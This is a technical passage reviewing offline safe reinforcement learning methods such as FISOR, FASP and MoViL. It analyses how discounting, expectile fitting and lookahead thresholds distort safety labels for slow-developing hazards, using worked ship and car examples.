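PROCO uses its dynamics model to simulate violations, but the model is least reliable inside hazards because safe data contain no examples of what happens there. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained on data in which a car never entered a certain forbidden region. When a simulated path entered that region, the model's next prediction put the car back in a safe place. A similar error in PROCO would erase the violation that the simulation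 was meant to produce.

Seo and colleagues' method treats a prediction as unsafe if several networks disagree about it, so it needs no description of the hazard. On a small driving task with 1,000 safe recordings and no violations, it recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. It was less effective when a robot arm had to pull a block from a stack. A version trained only on successful recordings failed in 28% of trials, compared with 20% when the data included failures and 41% with no safety filter.

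The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement between the networks stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. In such cases, taking the worst of five predictions gives little protection, and the main assumption of Theorem 4.4 fails. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot then observes, and make the safety estimate more cautious as the error grows. This works only while the robot is acting, so it can't correct labels during offline training.

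The permitted share of flagged data determines the safety margin, regardless of the actual hazard. The car's recording has 18 states, so flagging at least 10% of them means flagging at least two, at 28 and 26 metres. If the cost function uses distance alone, it must then treat everything within 28 metres of the wall as unsafe. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking at least $40 + 28 = 68$ metres from the wall to stay outside that zone. The recording starts at 60 metres, so all of it would count as unrecoverable. The rule imposes a wider margin when the crews or drivers in an archive were more careful. Xue and colleagues varied the language model, the number of corrections and the length of the simulations, but not the permitted range for the flagged share.

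## Why does safety over long horizons still fail?

Even when the data contain many violations, safety labels become less reliable the longer a violation takes to happen. A policy that runs longer also has more chances to make a mistake.

A safety label has to cover the longest time a controller can delay a violation it can't prevent. For a car that brakes slightly too late at 20 m/s, this is about four seconds, or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. Other dangers can take much longer. If a ship with ten hours of fuel left passes the last port it can reach, every policy leaves it adrift, but it breaks no constraint for the next 600 one-minute steps.

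### Discounting hides distant violations

FISOR learns its safety values with the discounted safety update, which mixes the present $h$ into every value. On benchmark tasks, $h$ is −1 in a safe state and a positive number $M$ in a violating one. If a violation is certain to follow in $k$ steps, the update gives

$$V_k = (1-\gamma)(-1) + \gamma V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_k = \gamma^k (M+1) - 1.$$

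Such a state is unrecoverable however large $k$ is, so its value should always be positive. But $V_k$ is positive only while $\gamma^k > 1/(M+1)$. Zheng and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, with $M = 25$ on the benchmark and $M = 1$ in their imitation experiments:

| Steps until the violation | Safety value with $M = 1$ | Safety value with $M = 25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 14.7 |
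| 100 | −0.27 | 8.5 |
| 300 | −0.90 | 0.28 |
| 400 | −0.96 | −0.53 |

The label is wrong beyond 68 steps with $M = 1$ and beyond 324 steps with $M = 25$. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because even perfect training would produce these values. The ship with fuel for 600 steps has a value of −0.94 even with $M = 25$, almost the same as the −1 of a ship that will never be in danger.

The limit depends on the number of steps, not the elapsed time. If the ship's controller acted once every ten minutes, the fuel would last 60 steps and the value would be 13.2, which gives the correct label. But a controller that acts so rarely is useless for avoiding other vessels.

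A distance-based $h$ can make the horizon even shorter. Suppose a ship has lost engine power and drifts towards the shore by one metre per step, until it is 20 metres inside the required clearance. Its true safety value is 20 throughout. The discounted value is −205 when the ship is 300 metres outside the clearance and becomes positive only in the last 50 metres, because the large negative values of $h$ along the way outweigh the small violation at the end.

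### A higher violation value makes labels too cautious

Raising $M$ extends the horizon, but it also makes FISOR label more viable states as unrecoverable, because its expectile fit with a weight of 0.9 isn't an exact minimum. Suppose that a share $p$ of the recorded actions in a state have the value −1 and the rest lead straight to a violation, with a value of about $M$. The fit $v$ satisfies

$$0.9\,p\,(v+1) = 0.1\,(1-p)(M-v).$$

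The state gets the label "viable" if $v \le 0$, which requires $p \ge M/(M+9)$. Together with the discount formula, this gives the trade-off:

| $M$ | Longest delay with a correct "unsafe" label | Share of safe actions needed for "viable" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 steps | 10% |
| 9 | 229 steps | 50% |
| 25 | 324 steps | 74% |
| 100 | 459 steps | 92% |
| 415 | 600 steps | 98% |

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of $M$, while the required share rises quickly. Setting $M$ to 415 would be just enough to detect the ship's fuel problem, but FISOR would then label a state near the shore unrecoverable if more than about one in 50 of the actions recorded there ran aground.

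The required share is lower when the violation is further away. With $M = 25$, an action that leads to a violation after 200 steps has a value of only about 2.5, so a share of 22% is enough. The same critic can therefore be too cautious near a hazard and not cautious enough far from it.

The excess caution also builds up along a path. Suppose that in every state of a narrow channel, 90% of the recorded actions are safe and 10% run aground at once. With $M = 25$, the last state before open water has a fitted value of −0.68, so FISOR labels it viable. In the state before it, safe actions then have a value of −0.68 instead of −1, which raises that state's fitted value to −0.37. The fitted values one and two steps further back are −0.07 and 0.23. FISOR therefore labels the ship's state unrecoverable four steps from open water, although about two-thirds of ships acting like the recorded crews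 would get through from there. With $M = 1$, the channel would have to be more than 100 steps long before FISOR labeled any of its states unrecoverable.

FISOR's other settings can soften the trade-off in two ways. One is to raise the expectile weight. With $M = 25$, a weight of 0.99 lowers the required share from 74% to 20%, but it makes the fit more sensitive to actions whose danger the critic underestimates. On CarPush1, Zheng and colleagues found that a higher weight made the policy more aggressive but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit.

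The other is a discount factor closer to 1. With $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9979$, the horizon is again about 324 steps, but the required share stays at 10%. Training is slower, since reducing an initial error by a given factor takes about 4.7 times as many updates as with $\gamma = 0.99$. FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, keeps the discounted update and $M = 25$, as FISOR's benchmark version does.

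### A longer lookahead in FASP

FASP's safety labels depend on how soon a violation follows in the recording. A lower threshold for the feasibility score labels steps further ahead of the violation "unsafe". Tao and colleagues tested five thresholds on three tasks, with the score's discount factor fixed at 0.95. The table gives the normalised reward and cost for each lookahead, counting the present step.

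| | 1 step | 6 steps | 14 steps | 24 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| CarCircle, reward | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| CarCircle, cost | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PointGoal2, reward | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PointGoal2, cost | 4.50 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| AntVelocity, reward | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
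| AntVelocity, cost | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tao and colleagues consider 6 steps best for CarCircle and 14 best for the other two tasks. These settings earned the most reward among those that met the cost limit. Beyond 14 steps, cost and reward both fell. On PointGoal2, going from 14 to 24 steps reduced the cost from 0.46 to 0.13 and the reward from 0.86 to 0.31. On AntVelocity, the policy earned no reward at the lowest threshold.

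The last column is inconsistent. The lookahead is the number of steps $H$ for which $0.95^H$ equals the threshold, rounded up. This formula matches the other columns, but for a threshold of 0.10 it gives 45 steps, not 32. A lookahead of 32 would match a threshold of 0.20, so either the threshold or the lookahead could be wrong. The overall pattern is the same either way.

Most of the differences between thresholds are too large to be noise. CarCircle and AntVelocity also appear in FASP's main comparison, with costs of 0.07 and 0.00 instead of 0.02 and 0.07. If those runs used the same threshold of 0.50, a difference of about 0.05 means little, but the fall in reward from 0.86 to 0.31 is far larger.

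Reward falls because FASP labels states by what the behaviour policy did next, so a longer lookahead also flags states from which a better controller could easily stay safe. For the driver who travels at 5 m/s and never brakes, a 45-step lookahead labels states within 22 metres of the wall "unsafe", although the car can stop in 2.5 metres.

Exact viability labels don't have this problem. A longer horizon removes only states that are truly unrecoverable, and the labels stop changing once the horizon covers the longest possible delay. The sweep therefore shows that 14 steps suit FASP's score on these tasks, not that dangers further ahead are unimportant.

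### Small errors add up

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of missing a hazard at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep it below 5%, the rate per step would have to be about one in 20,000.

The rate of missed hazards depends on both the policy and its safety check. If the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of steps and the check misses 10% of them, a hazard gets through in 0.1% of steps. If the check misses only 0.42%, the rate at which MoViL misjudged unrecoverable states for the Dubins car, the chance of a missed hazard in 1,000 steps falls to about 4%. But the policy and the check may fail together because both learn from the same records. In waters where crews rarely sailed, the policy is more likely to propose a dangerous action and the check is more likely to accept it.

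#### When errors depend on each other

Errors that depend on each other aren't always worse than independent ones. If the average rate stays at 0.1% per step but errors come in bursts of ten, only about 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes contain any errors.

Drift is more harmful because it raises the error rate itself. A small mistake can take a ship into water that few crews crossed, where the next mistake is more likely. Suppose that:

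- In familiar water, the policy misses a hazard in 0.01% of steps.
- In 0.2% of steps, a harmless mistake takes the ship into unfamiliar water.
- There, the policy misses a hazard in 2% of steps.

| Behaviour | Chance of a missed hazard in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| The ship never leaves familiar water | 9.5% |
| It drifts away and never returns | 86% |
| It has a 10% chance per step of returning | 35% |

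The rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the ability to recover can matter. This is consistent with FISOR's ablation, where giving unrecoverable states no weight in training raised the cost on all six tasks.

#### Coverage of the learned policy's states

Zheng and colleagues name drift as one likely reason why FISOR still breaks constraints on some tasks. Their safety argument needs the data to cover the states that the new policy visits:

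$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{D}(s)} \le C.$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the learned policy visits state $s$, $d^{D}(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs in the data, and $C$ is a finite number. If crews spent 0.1% of their time near a shoal and the new policy spends 5% there, $C$ must be at least 50. If the policy reaches a state that is missing from the data, no finite $C$ is large enough. Zheng and colleagues describe keeping a policy strictly within the data as a longstanding problem.

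An alternative is to estimate the safety value of the current policy, so that the critic accounts for what this policy will do later. But the policy and critic then have to train together, which can be unstable. Zheng and colleagues adapted the online method RCRL to recorded data, adding a term to keep its actions close to the recorded ones. On the eight Bullet tasks, it had an average normalised cost of 17.13 and an average reward of −0.08, compared with a cost of 0.10 and a reward of 0.39 for FISOR. Zheng and colleagues attribute RCRL's poor results to both the joint training and the remaining drift from the recorded actions.

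When trained on a tenth of the data, FISOR became slightly less safe but still met the cost limit, while several other methods failed to. Separate training seems to make a policy less fragile when data are scarce, though this test didn't measure how far each policy drifted.

Zheng and colleagues suggest continuing FISOR's training online after the offline stage. This would directly address drift, because the new records would come from states the policy actually reaches. But collecting them would require an imperfect policy to act in the real world, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

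### Tests rarely include slow dangers

In the Dubins car test of MoViL's accuracy, unavoidable collisions happen within about one second, so Wang and Zhang could stop the recursion after 20 to 23 rounds, or about two seconds of driving. No recording was longer than 64 steps.

The main test in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* has the same limitation. It also uses a Dubins car, but with an obstacle of radius 0.5 instead of 0.8. If the car heads straight for the centre and turns slightly too late, it hits the obstacle after about 0.84 seconds. The paper's other test is whether a simple moving object can reach a target. With unlimited time it can do so from anywhere, so there is no boundary to check.

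FISOR's discounted update can easily represent delays of this length, even with $M = 1$. The Dubins results are therefore weak evidence about which method would work best when a violation takes hundreds of steps to occur.

DSRL episodes are much longer, and low average costs on them are evidence that a policy can stay mostly safe for a whole episode. But a long episode doesn't necessarily contain dangers that a policy must act on far in advance. If a robot can always stop or turn away within a second, a policy that handles the next second correctly can stay safe indefinitely. FASP's results suggest that many DSRL tasks are like this, since labels with a lookahead of 14 steps were enough to meet the cost limit on all three tasks in the sweep.

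A more informative test would vary the delay. For example, researchers could simulate ships that need 10, 100 or 1,000 steps to stop and compare each method's labels with the exact labels. For each delay, they could report the share of unrecoverable states that each method labelled safe. A single average can hide failures at long delays if most of the tested states are close to the hazard.

### Updates that preserve the sign

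*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* removes the sign error that discounting causes. With one step per update and positive values meaning unsafe, its rule for avoiding hazards is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max\big\{h(s),\; \gamma \min_a V(s')\big\}.$$

The solution is the largest value that $\gamma^t h(s_t)$ reaches along the safest path. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ moves $h(s_t)$ closer to zero but never changes its sign, so the solution is positive exactly when a violation is unavoidable. This update is a contraction, like the discounted safety update.

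If a violation of size $M$ is certain in $k$ steps, the value is $\gamma^k M$ instead of $\gamma^k(M+1) - 1$. For the ship with fuel for 600 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, $\gamma^k M$ is 0.0024, which has the correct sign but is barely above zero.

For viable states, the safety margin vanishes. If $h$ is −1 at every future step, the discounted values are −1, −0.99, −0.98 and so on, approaching 0. Over an infinite horizon, the worst of them is 0 for every viable state, no matter how close it is to a hazard. A learned critic hardly ever outputs exactly zero, and Zheng and colleagues raised this objection to a cost limit of zero.

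A small positive threshold would allow for these errors, but it would bring back a finite horizon. With a threshold of 0.001, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, a state more than 687 steps from a violation would count as safe. The paper also has a version for a fixed number of steps, in which safe states keep a negative value. But over 600 steps, a ship with $h = -1$ throughout has a value of −0.0024 and one that runs out of fuel at the last step has a value of 0.0024, so a network error of 0.01 could reverse either label.

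The paper's experiments use a lower discount factor, which shrinks distant values faster. The paper lists 0.951 per 0.1-second step, although its stated discount rate of 1 per second gives 0.905. Even at 0.951, a violation of size 1 that is 30 seconds away has a value of about 0.0000003. The method was still almost as accurate as MoViL in Wang and Zhang's Dubins test, so its small margins did little harm at delays of about a second.

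#### Obstacles to using the update offline

The published algorithm needs known dynamics because, for every sampled state, it simulates each action from a finite list and keeps the best (minimum) result. An offline method would have to learn a dynamics model or estimate that minimum from recorded actions.

FISOR's expectile regression cannot be used directly with the sign-preserving update, which gives safe actions a value of 0 and unsafe ones a positive value. Any weighted average of the two is positive, so a single unsafe recorded action would be enough to label the state unrecoverable. In FISOR, safe actions have a value of −1, which can offset some unsafe ones. A positive threshold would help here too, but it would again limit the horizon.

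Convergence is also uncertain when a neural network represents the values. The paper proves that repeated updates approach the correct values if nothing else changes them. In practice, training fits a network to the results after each update, and the two steps together may not be a contraction. Existing error bounds for this kind of training apply to sums of rewards, and the paper leaves extending them to future work.

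One possible safeguard is to check the network after training. If one more exact update would change no value by more than $\epsilon$, the contraction property guarantees that every value is within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true one. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is at most 0.1. Viable states have an estimate of at most 0.1, and a state that leads to a violation of size 1 is certain to have a higher estimate only if the violation is at most 160 steps away. The paper suggests that an existing certification method based on such checks may extend to its update, but computing an exact update again requires the dynamics.

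*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, sums a cost along the path instead of taking the worst moment. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* describes this approach as also having both a contraction and the correct reachability meaning. But discounting shrinks a distant cost just as it shrinks a distant $h$, so small margins will probably remain a problem.

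### Yes-or-no targets for each horizon

MoViL's yes-or-no targets avoid the problem of shrinking margins. With perfect classifiers, the ship short of fuel would drop out of the viable set after about 600 rounds, and its target would be as clear as that of a ship about to run aground.

In practice, the horizon depends on when training stops. Wang and Zhang allow at most 100 rounds on benchmark tasks, so the ship would keep its "safe" label. With these settings, MoViL's horizon is shorter than the 324 steps that FISOR can cover in theory.

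More rounds would be feasible. The first round takes 10,000 training steps and each later one takes 2,000, so 100 rounds take 208,000 steps and 600 rounds would take about 1.2 million, compared with 1 million for FISOR.

The stopping rule could still end training too early, because it tolerates small changes in the share of held-out states that remain. With 4,096 held-out states, a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points is about 20 states. If a slow danger affects only 15 of them, removing those 15 can't keep the recursion going, however many rounds the user allows.

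Errors can also build up over rounds. If each round wrongly removed 0.1% of the remaining viable states, about 10% would be gone after 100 rounds and 45% after 600. MoViL limits such losses by protecting states from which a recording continues safely. In round $k$, however, it protects a state only if the recording contains at least $k$ more safe steps. In a dataset like the Dubins one, with recordings of at most 64 steps, the protection would end after round 64.

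Wrongly kept states are more dangerous. A later round can still remove them, but every round's classifier learns from the same recordings and may repeat the mistake. If every round keeps an unrecoverable state, earlier states that lead to it can also keep their "safe" labels.
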